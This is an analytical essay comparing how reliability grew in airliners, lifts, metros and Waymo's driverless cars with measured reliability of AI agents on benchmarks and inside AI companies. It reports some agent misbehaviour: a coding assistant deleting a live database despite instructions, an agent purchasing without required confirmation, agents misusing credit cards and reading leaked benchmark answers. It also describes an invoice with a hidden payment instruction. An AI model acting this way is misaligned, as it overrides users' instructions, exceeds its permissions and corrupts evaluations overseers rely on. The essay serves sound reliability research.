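Airliners fly no faster than they did in 1958, but they have become far safer. In a study described by MIT News, Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-author estimated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world will die on it. MIT News also gives his figures for the decades in between, taken from an AFP report.

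| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
| --- | --- |
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39 between the first period and the last, halving about every nine years. That is close to the 50% drop per decade in Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*. Barnett compares the trend to Moore's law; both are roughly exponential, but the fall in risk is much slower. At this rate, cutting the risk to a tenth takes about thirty years. Nearly all of the improvement came after the last official airspeed record, in 1976, so machines can keep getting more reliable after they stop getting faster.

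A single year's death toll is a poor guide to the trend in airline safety. *Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) notes that accidents killed seven people out of four billion passengers in 2017. In 2025 they killed 420, more than half of them in one Air India crash. *The art, science and AI of reviewing global airline safety performance* (Learmount, 2026) compares this with 2,230 deaths in 1985, when far fewer people flew, but adds that the yearly figures have stayed fairly level over the past decade. Progress may have slowed, but with so few crashes, it will take years to be sure.

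A British airliner made the first automatic landing with paying passengers in 1965, but sixty years later airliners still fly with two pilots in the cockpit. Barnett's figures measure aircraft, crews and air traffic controllers together, so they include every occasion when a pilot corrected a machine's error.

### What made flying safer

Much of the improvement in reliability came from investigating accidents. After two Comet jet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, British investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal gave way. They found metal fatigue, and other companies made their later jets safer by designing against it.

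Designers also fit two or more of almost everything that keeps an aircraft in the air. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 10,000 flights, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same flight only once in 100 million. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both systems, double failures will happen about once in a million flights, a hundred times as often. In 1989 a DC-10's tail engine broke apart and cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. A firm that has one copy of an AI model check another copy's work should expect a similar problem, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

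Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to convince regulators that any failure that would destroy it is extremely improbable, which in practice means less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a prototype for that long, so engineers combine the measured failure rates of the parts with their knowledge of how the parts work together. Engineers can't do an equivalent calculation for an AI model, because nobody can divide one into parts with known failure rates.

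Training is the remaining cause. Learmount credits better engines and clearer cockpit displays for much of the progress, but worries that pilots of very reliable aircraft become so comfortable that a sudden fault startles them. Airlines therefore train crews to handle problems that no checklist covers. An office worker who approves an AI tool's output all day may also become less alert as the tool improves, but usually gets no such training.

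### Why each gain in reliability can take longer

Engineers often describe this kind of improvement with Duane's law. J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, published it in 1964 after plotting the failures of several kinds of machinery, including aircraft generators and a jet engine. He found that

M(T) = bT^α,

where T is the total time for which engineers have tested the machine, M is the average time between failures so far, and b and α are constants. The exponent α is typically between about 0.3 and 0.5. It depends on how well the engineers find and fix the cause of each failure. If they only repair the machine and carry on, α is zero and reliability doesn't improve.

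This is a power law, so reliability grows by a constant percentage each time total testing doubles, rather than in each period of time as with exponential growth. Suppose that a team tests a machine at a steady pace and that α is 0.4. Doubling the time between failures then takes 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7, times as much total testing. The table starts after one month of tests and compares this growth with an exponential whose first doubling takes equally long.

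| Time between failures, compared with month 1 | Total testing under Duane's law | Total testing if growth is exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 times | 32 months | 10 months |
| 8 times | 15 years | 15 months |
| 16 times | 85 years | 20 months |

The slowdown makes sense because common faults show up first. Once engineers fix a fault that appears every ten hours, they may have to wait a thousand hours to see the next one.

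Reliability can still grow exponentially under Duane's law if total testing does. Wright's law and Moore's law for costs are related in the same way. If total testing doubles every year and α is 0.4, the time between failures doubles every two and a half years.

Airline safety improved faster than Duane's law would predict. With the same exponent, the 18-fold fall in risk since 1978–87 would have required total flying experience to grow about 1,400-fold, but Learmount puts today's passenger numbers at only about four times those of 1980. The law describes engineers debugging one design, whereas airlines also replaced old aircraft with new ones and changed the rules and the training. AI developers replace their designs too, so Duane's law doesn't show that AI's failure rate must fall slowly. But it is a reason to doubt that a failure rate will keep halving at regular intervals just because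 it has halved a few times already.

### Lifts without operators and trains without drivers

Passengers were operating push-button lifts themselves in about 1900, but most large buildings kept their operators for another half-century, partly for technical reasons. An early push-button lift answered one call at a time and did not respond to others until it had finished, which was tolerable in a small block of flats but not in an office tower with thousands of workers. Engineers still had to make lifts stop level with the floor automatically, design automatic doors that would not close on people, and automate how a group of lifts shared calls. Otis, the American lift company, installed a system that did all this in a Dallas office tower in 1950.

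After that, the obstacles were mostly habit and distrust. Many passengers disliked riding without an operator, so manufacturers fitted telephones and prominent stop buttons. Owners had a strong reason to persist, since operators cost money and a 1945 strike had shown how much New York depended on them. Automatic lifts spread quickly through large buildings during the 1950s and 1960s.

Trains followed a similar path, more slowly. London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations, but a member of staff in the cab closed the doors and started each trip. Kobe in Japan opened a line with no staff on board in 1981, and Lille in France opened a driverless metro in 1983. Paris finished converting its oldest line in 2012. By 2018, 35 years after the Lille metro opened, driverless lines still made up less than a tenth of the world's metro track. Adoption has been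 slow because an old line needs new signals and often platform doors, drivers' unions resist the change, and a city rebuilds a metro line only once every few decades.

Engineers made lifts and metro trains simpler to run before they removed the operator. A lift runs in a closed shaft, and a driverless metro has a track that nothing else uses. Both can also respond safely to trouble, since a lift can grip its rails and a train can brake. People could leave these machines unattended because their failures were mild as well as rare. A car, by contrast, shares the road with pedestrians, cyclists and fallen branches, and stopping suddenly may cause a crash.

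### Driverless cars

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brake. No company offered the public rides in a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020, 25 years later.

Progress on driverless vehicles looked faster to outsiders. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a desert race for such vehicles in 2004, and none got beyond eight miles of the roughly 140-mile course. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six completed a race through mock city streets. Some of the engineers, including Dmitri Dolgov, then started Google's self-driving project, as he recalls in an interview with a16z. The project later became Waymo.

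The desert trials misled even people who were sceptical about progress in transport. *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (Crooked Timber, 2021) describes how its writer, after arguing for years that computing was advancing while transport stood still, took the trials as a sign that computing had finally reached transport. In fact, the trials had solved "only the easiest part of the problem".

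#### The promises of the 2010s

Rodney Brooks has kept a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were for dates up to the end of 2025. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that all eighteen missed their dates and that none had come true even late. Ford had expected to bring self-driving cars to market in 2021, but Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion (Brooks, 2023). In 2019 Tesla's chief executive promised a million robotaxis on the road by 2020, and Brooks put the actual number at zero.

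Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given date.

| Brooks's prediction | Date | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in a major American city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | He counts it as correct |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | Not before 2028 | He has already counted it as correct |
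| Driverless taxis in part of a major city, with any pick-up and drop-off point | Not before 2032 | Waymo has come close in San Francisco, but he leaves it open |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | Not before 2027, but by 2031 | No city has plans |

Brooks did much better than the executives, and says he was if anything a little too optimistic. But a "not before" prediction about a slow technology is easy to get right, because it remains correct even if the thing never happens. The third row is the real test. At the start of 2025, Brooks admitted that Waymo offered something that looked and felt like this service, eight years before the earliest date he had given. He declined to count it because people help the cars remotely and the cars can't always stop where a passenger wants.

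Brooks (2026) relaxed the rule about remote help in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, but only for the prediction about 50 cities. Under the relaxed rule, the third prediction would also look too pessimistic, unless the objection about stopping places is enough to defend it. Brooks also expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026, and Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that it had reached 14 by September.

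A bet between two journalists came closer to testing a predicted date. In 2010 Ryan Avent thought his baby daughter would never need to learn to drive. Timothy B. Lee disagreed and bet him $500. The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010) gives the terms. For Avent to win, a person without a licence had to be able to get into a commercially available driverless car in Washington, name an address in Philadelphia and sleep until it arrived, by the girl's sixteenth birthday in 2026. Nobody was allowed to guide the car from inside or "over the air". In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) announced that the bet had come due in March and that he had won.

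Lee was right about that trip but less clearly about the technology. He had also doubted that consumers would get self-driving cars before the 2030s, but by 2026 people in several cities could order a driverless taxi with an app. A forecaster can win a bet that machines won't run unattended everywhere by a given date and still underestimate how soon they will do so in some places.

#### Waymo's record

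Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California alone, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

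Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of average human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same cities. The cars had three crashes that caused a death or serious injury, while human drivers would have had about 58, so the reduction was 95%. They had 183 crashes that caused any injury, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

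Waymo chose the methods for this comparison, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. It read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an overall crash rate 68% lower than human drivers' and an injury crash rate 81% lower. Results varied by city, with rates 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

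Some of the advantage comes from how Waymo uses its cars. They often drive empty, so fewer people are aboard to be hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. The cars in the study also stayed off freeways, and Quartz (2026) adds that they drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo later began driving on freeways, but Brooks reports that it pulled back in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Despite several years of good results on city streets, the cars were not ready for freeways. Also, 271 million miles is only about the minimum needed to show that the cars match human drivers on deaths alone.

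Even with these reservations, the injury figures are strong evidence that a driverless machine operating in public can be safer than the people it replaces.

Nobody can say the same of Waymo's American rivals, because the IIHS found that they don't publish the mileage needed to work out a crash rate. General Motors shut down its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and the company was not open about it. Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs a small service in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla's taxis in Austin still had a safety monitor on board, or a chase car behind, when Brooks wrote in mid-2026.

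#### The people behind the cars

Waymo's cars can send a request for advice to a person in confusing situations. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company told Congress its staff have never driven the cars remotely on American roads. The staff answer questions or suggest a route, which the car then drives itself. Gig workers also close doors that passengers have left open.

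In February, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Brooks mentions a belief that driverless taxis need help every few miles, though the companies don't publish the rate. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 700,000 minutes of work a week, in which Waymo's cars drove 4 million miles. The agents could therefore give at most about one minute of help for every six miles. If the cars do need help every few miles, most requests must take only seconds to handle.

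These taxis count as unattended because nobody approves each manoeuvre, but remote staff can help them. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the useful question is whether the car and its remote helper are safe enough together. Outsiders have little information to judge this. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies about their remote staff and found that practices varied widely and the companies disclosed little about them.

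This arrangement depends on the car detecting when it needs help, which it doesn't always do. Brooks describes an empty Waymo outside his house that tried to squeeze past a delivery truck with a long load sticking out of the back. He stood in the road and made it retreat, but it tried twice more before it stopped and turned round, apparently after a person had told it to.

There also have to be enough helpers. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes asked a person to confirm. So many asked at once that a queue built up, and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. One helper for every 43 cars is enough when the cars need help at different times. An office that relies on one employee to answer questions from dozens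 of AI agents could face the same queue if a bank changed its website and many agents got stuck at once.

#### What the delay means

Anyone who planned around the 2017 promises about driverless cars lost money. A haulier who stopped training drivers, or a city that stopped building car parks, would have acted too early. The engineers' demonstrations were genuine, but they showed that a car could complete a journey. Making failures rare took far longer. Regulation explains only some of the delay, since Arizona had welcomed driverless testing since 2015 and the service there took another five years to open.

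The people who gave up on driverless cars were also wrong. In his 2023 scorecard, Brooks quoted a complaint that the industry had spent $100 billion and was going nowhere, and he judged Cruise to be decades from profit. Within three years Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Waymo started on the wide, dry streets of Phoenix and expanded to harder places one at a time, much as automatic lifts spread from blocks of flats to office towers.

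The second lesson is less secure than the first, because it draws on lifts, metros and taxis, which did eventually run without an operator. Airliners still have pilots. Brooks's list also includes robots that carry a parcel from the van into the house, and he has yet to see a plausible demonstration of one. History gives reason to expect that unattended operation will arrive late, and in the easiest settings first, but doesn't guarantee it for every job.

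### How software agents differ

Developers can improve software agents much faster than engineers can improve lifts or aircraft. Engineers may need years to fix a signal fault along a whole metro line, while an AI company can replace a model for all its customers overnight, though those customers then have to repeat their tests.

Software agents are also far easier to test. Under Duane's law with α at 0.4, making a machine ten times as reliable takes about 316 times as much total testing. For Waymo's cars, that would be some 86 billion miles. A company can run thousands of copies of a software agent at once, so it might complete a comparable increase in testing in weeks. But a trial helps only if someone notices the failure and can correct its cause. An agent's mistakes can be harder to notice than a car crash, because a wrong figure in a report may look just like a right one.

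Driving is also a single job. Waymo's cars turn, stop and give way billions of times, and what they learn at one junction is useful at the next. An office agent might book travel and then amend a contract, and each task has its own rare faults. A thousand hours of testing spread evenly over a hundred kinds of task is only ten hours on each. This is a reason to expect unattended agents to appear first in narrow, repetitive work.

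Unlike a lift cable, an AI agent receives messages from people, some of whom will look for ways to make it fail. A thief can send an invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay a different account. Failure rates from ordinary work are a poor measure of this risk. Suppose a certain wording fools the agent and appears by chance in one document in a million. Tests on typical documents would almost never find it, but a thief who found it could use it every time, against every firm with the same agent. Aviation faced this problem in September 2001, when hijackers used mechanically sound aircraft as weapons. Airlines responded with reinforced cockpit doors, which limit what an attacker can reach but don't make engines more reliable.

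## How reliable AI agents are in tests and at work

Most tests of AI give a model one attempt at each task and report the share it gets right. Two agents could both score 90% on such a test, even if one fails at random and the other always fails on the same tenth of the tasks. The second would be easier to leave unsupervised, because its owner could learn which tasks not to give it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The Princeton University researchers took their definition of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat reliability as separate from average performance.

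### Princeton's twelve measures

The Princeton team tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

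The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agents' tools fail a fifth of the time, and changed details such as date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. This gave them twelve measures in four groups.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same |
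| Robustness | How far accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score for both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm it does when it breaks one |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

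#### Once in five tries, or five times out of five

An agent's results over several attempts can support two very different claims. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then over k attempts

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k, and P(success every time) = p^k.

Researchers use pass@k for the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k for the chance that it succeeds in all k. If an agent has a 90% chance of issuing a refund correctly, then over five attempts it has a 99.999% chance of getting the refund right at least once, but only a 59% chance of getting it right every time. With a 50% chance per attempt, the two figures are 97% and 3%.

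If ten kinds of refund are equally common, an agent that always handles nine of them correctly and always gets the tenth wrong also averages 90%, but both of its other figures are 90% too.

A programmer who can test five versions of a program and keep the best benefits from a high pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The relevant figure for an agent that issues refunds unsupervised is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Rabanser and colleagues found a substantial gap between the two for every model they tested.

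### Reliability rose less than accuracy

*New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, describes the first results, which came out in February and covered 14 models released over 18 months. Accuracy improved substantially over that time, but reliability improved only modestly. The three big American developers had similar results.

The published version covers 15 models and 24 months, and adds GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. The gap between accuracy and reliability has not narrowed. According to Princeton's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the new models were noticeably more accurate, but their reliability improved only slightly on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In late November the tracker still had no results for the current leading models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

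The tracker's scores show where the gains came from.

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Tasks with no broken rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most accurate | 80% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 99% |
| Most reliable | 75% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 98% |
| Least accurate | 17% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 67% |

The slow rise is partly due to how the score is calculated. Even the least accurate agent scored 0.92 for robustness, which left little room for improvement. The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is now the share of the five attempts that succeeded. An agent that fails all five attempts therefore gets the full score of 1, while a more useful agent that succeeds in four of them gets 0.36. That helps to explain why the least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, nearly as high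 as the most accurate one, at 0.85. The small rise in the overall score therefore means that agents' remaining failures are nearly as erratic as before, not that agents fail almost as often.

Some of the gain in predictability is less impressive than it looks, because the combined score used in the table can rise with accuracy alone. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, the gap is 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its score equals its accuracy. The most accurate agent had an accuracy of 80% and scored 0.81, about the same as if it had always reported 100% confidence.

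#### Knowing when to ask for help

An agent that could tell when it was likely to fail would be much safer to run unsupervised, because it could pass those cases to a person, as Waymo's cars do. To test whether agents can tell, the Princeton team paired each success with each failure and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Guessing would score 50%. The most accurate agent scored 54%, and the highest score among the 15 agents was 75%.

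Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate. But if an agent assigns 80% confidence to every task and gets 80% of them right, its confidence matches its results perfectly overall without helping users find the 20% it got wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that models' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures had generally improved on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

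The agents coped well when a tool stopped responding, but some were much more sensitive to changes in wording. For example, an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The team suggests that larger models have more ways to do a task and so vary more from one run to the next.

Safety improved the most. The weakest agent broke a rule in a third of its tasks, and the most accurate one in about 1%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. Another AI model produced these figures by judging the transcripts. The 26 tasks were each run five times, and 130 attempts are too few to measure a mistake that happens once in a thousand.

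#### Corrections to the study

Readers found an error in the February version's consistency formula, which gave a task a score of zero if any of its five attempts had a different outcome from the others. That version's scores of 30% to 75% are therefore the share of tasks on which all five attempts had the same outcome. The corrected formula gives scores of 0.55 to 0.87.

The team also found that agents had access to GAIA's answers. One file stored the answer beside the question, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted copies of the test. Other faults lowered the agents' scores. For example, they failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing. The published results reflect fixes for these problems.

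#### When reliability might catch up

Rabanser and colleagues calculate that a straight line through their results would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They don't believe this projection, partly because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

We can work out what that expectation implies. Let u be the distance from a perfect score. A line that reaches zero in three years removes a third of today's u each year. If progress starts at that pace but every tenfold reduction takes equally long, then

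u(t) = u₀e^(−t/3),

and each tenfold reduction takes 3 ln 10, or about 6.9 years. An agent at 0.85 today would reach 0.99 in about eight years. Under the half-life model, by contrast, a tenfold fall in the failure rate takes only about a year at the current pace. The two estimates concern different things, since a longer time horizon makes failures rarer and Princeton's score mostly describes what the remaining failures are like.

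If failures become rare enough, it may not matter how erratic they are. Rabanser and colleagues consider this objection and put the threshold for high-stakes unattended work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it.

### Newer models, easy questions and messy offices

Two tests from November include the models missing from Princeton's tracker. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 current models questions that people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The Google DeepMind team wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants and gave a model credit for consistency only if it answered all four correctly.

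The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and got at least one answer right in every group of four. But they got all four right in an average of only 85.8% of groups. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, with 92.4%, which means it gave at least one wrong answer in about one group in thirteen.

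Four independent answers that are each 96% to 98% likely to be right will all be right 85% to 92% of the time. That is close to the measured results, so the mistakes seem to be scattered across groups instead of concentrated in a few that a model can't do. Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer might remove many of these mistakes. About three-quarters of the wrong answers involved reading images, so an agent that works only with text should do better than these scores suggest, but one that reads photographs of receipts may not.

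The exam tests short answers, while ShellBench tests whole office jobs. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes its 100 everyday tasks, which come with brief instructions and a cluttered workspace of emails, calendars, spreadsheets and receipts. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, fully completed about six tasks in ten. On one test GPT-6 Astra completed 75% of tasks, but the figure fell to 49% when the testers repeated the test twice. If 49% is the share it completed all three times, its failures tended slightly to recur on the same tasks, since three independent attempts with a 75% chance of success each would have given 42%.

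About half of the failures came from leaving out information, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already found it. A reader of the finished report will find such an omission hard to notice because nothing on the page is wrong.

Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) found safety failures in 15.7% of attempts. That is much worse than the 1% or 2% for the best agents in Princeton's tracker, though the two projects use different tasks and definitions. The OpenClaw Foundation runs ShellBench and also develops agent software that competes in it, so it benefits from the benchmark's finding that open-source agent software was slightly more accurate than Anthropic's Claude Code. The foundation has less reason to exaggerate the failures of agents in general.

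### Delegated work inside the AI companies

Benchmarks, even messy ones, use tasks designed as tests. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also estimates how often coding agents finished real work for the company's own researchers without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
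| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones in seven months, which is fast for this field. But agents working alone still left more than half of the tasks unfinished.

Agents' success rates vary widely by kind of work, which the averages don't show. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) makes the first figure sound better than it is for unattended work, because a person still has to check a monitor that fails about one time in five.

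#### What the success rates leave out

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole rise in the success rate. Researchers who learn what agents do well will give them more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. But as they come to trust agents, they may also give them harder and vaguer jobs, which lowers it.

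The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, which is some evidence for the second effect. It also reported that more than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. A researcher might step in because the agent is stuck, or only because they have had a better idea. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the September figures excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

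According to Google DeepMind's October figure, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so at most about one in eight went through on the agent's work alone. The 88% isn't a failure rate either, because a person can improve a change that would have worked anyway.

Anthropic uses a third measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The figure, which is based partly on Claude's own ratings, therefore measures how much people delegate and gives little evidence of how safely they could stop supervising it.

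OpenAI's researchers complained in interviews about poor research judgement and "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. On 6 October the company released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined one argument and other work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen more.

#### A rough time horizon for real work

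OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of a time horizon on real tasks. The estimate assumes that the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount each time a task doubles in length, as in METR's formula, and uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours to represent the two bands. The curve through those figures gives these horizons.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
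| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues measured on benchmark tasks. Agents became much more likely to finish a long job, but the 80% horizon, the length of job they finish four times out of five, barely changed. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie far below the shortest tasks in OpenAI's data, and a change of a few percentage points in either band would shift them a lot.

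### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Ramez Naam compares data of this kind with forecasts based on benchmarks. For each company, he converts the Epoch Capabilities Index score of its models into the METR time horizon that the score would predict at 80% success, then compares this with the horizon that the company's internal data imply. He finds that the benchmark-based estimate is 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates by even more, with ratios of 111 and 114.

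He also looks at the best models available on 1 September, for which the index predicts an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, so his estimates must be about 12 and 9 minutes. The OpenAI estimate is close to the 16 minutes in the table above.

Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. The rough estimates above also suggest this. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months becomes almost four times as long in seven months, while the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks rose by less than a third.

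His explanation is that tasks with checkable answers are tidier than real work. He credits METR with recognising the problem and trying to fix it.

Part of the gap may come from differences in how METR and OpenAI measure task length. METR's human times are for people new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code and works four times as fast, a task that METR would call two hours long would count as half an hour. A 33-fold gap would then shrink to about eightfold. That is still large, and a constant fourfold difference in speed would not by itself explain why the gap is growing.

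#### Three objections

Naam's essay responds to three criticisms, and they differ in how much of the gap they could explain.

Some critics say that the Epoch index is not the ideal measure, and converting it to time horizons does seem to give very high figures. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours for September is at 80% success, but the best public models in METR's November report had horizons of up to 27 hours at only 50%. If their results fall off with task length as Opus 4.6's did, their 80% horizon would be a little over two and a half hours, which is about 13 times Naam's 12 minutes. Under the half-life model, it would be nearly nine hours, or about 43 times. Both ratios are well below the 133 that Naam's 26.7 hours gives, but they still leave a gap of at least tenfold.

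It is also possible that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies whose data Naam used. He has little Anthropic data because the company has published less, which he criticises. A 33-fold lead would be about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the current pace. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores on the Epoch index, which doesn't suggest a lead that large, at least between models on sale. Anthropic's unreleased models could be further ahead.

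The third criticism is that some of the tasks may be impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could do, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work, and failing at such a task doesn't show that an agent is unreliable. Impossible tasks lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Removing that share from OpenAI's October figures raises the estimated 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 33. The share of impossible tasks would have to be much higher to close the gap, and it would also have to rise over time to explain why the gap is widening.

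Impossible tasks also come up in delegated work. The success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that recognises and reports such a task from one that hands in something plausible, though the second can cause much more trouble.

The benchmark trend may still be a good guide to how fast benchmark horizons will grow. To apply it to their own work, readers would first need to divide the horizon by roughly ten to forty at 80% success, and that divisor may change.

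### What people already let agents do alone

People are already using AI agents despite these problems. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, after launching them in September on more expensive plans.

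A failure rate that would worry a firm may seem fine to one customer. Suppose an agent makes two purchases a week for its user and gets one in 1,000 wrong. The user will see a wrong purchase about once in ten years. A million such users will together have 2,000 wrong purchases a week, which the seller or the bank will have to sort out.

At OpenAI, supervision is already thin for much of the work. The Rundown AI reports that in October, agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher each day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day watching them could give each hour of agent work about ten minutes. The agents work alone most of the time, and people look at the results.

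The division of labour between people and AI agents often depends on whether someone can undo the action. In an example from Anthropic, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish tools that assist a person from tools that act alone. They think coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code. They also think an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably can be a good assistant and an unacceptable replacement for a person. They cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI.

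#### Incidents

Agents have already made serious mistakes with real accounts and data. Rabanser and colleagues list several from before 2026. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without asking for the required confirmation. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports similar behaviour in tests. Logs from 21,730 runs showed agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks, which a simple success score would not have revealed.

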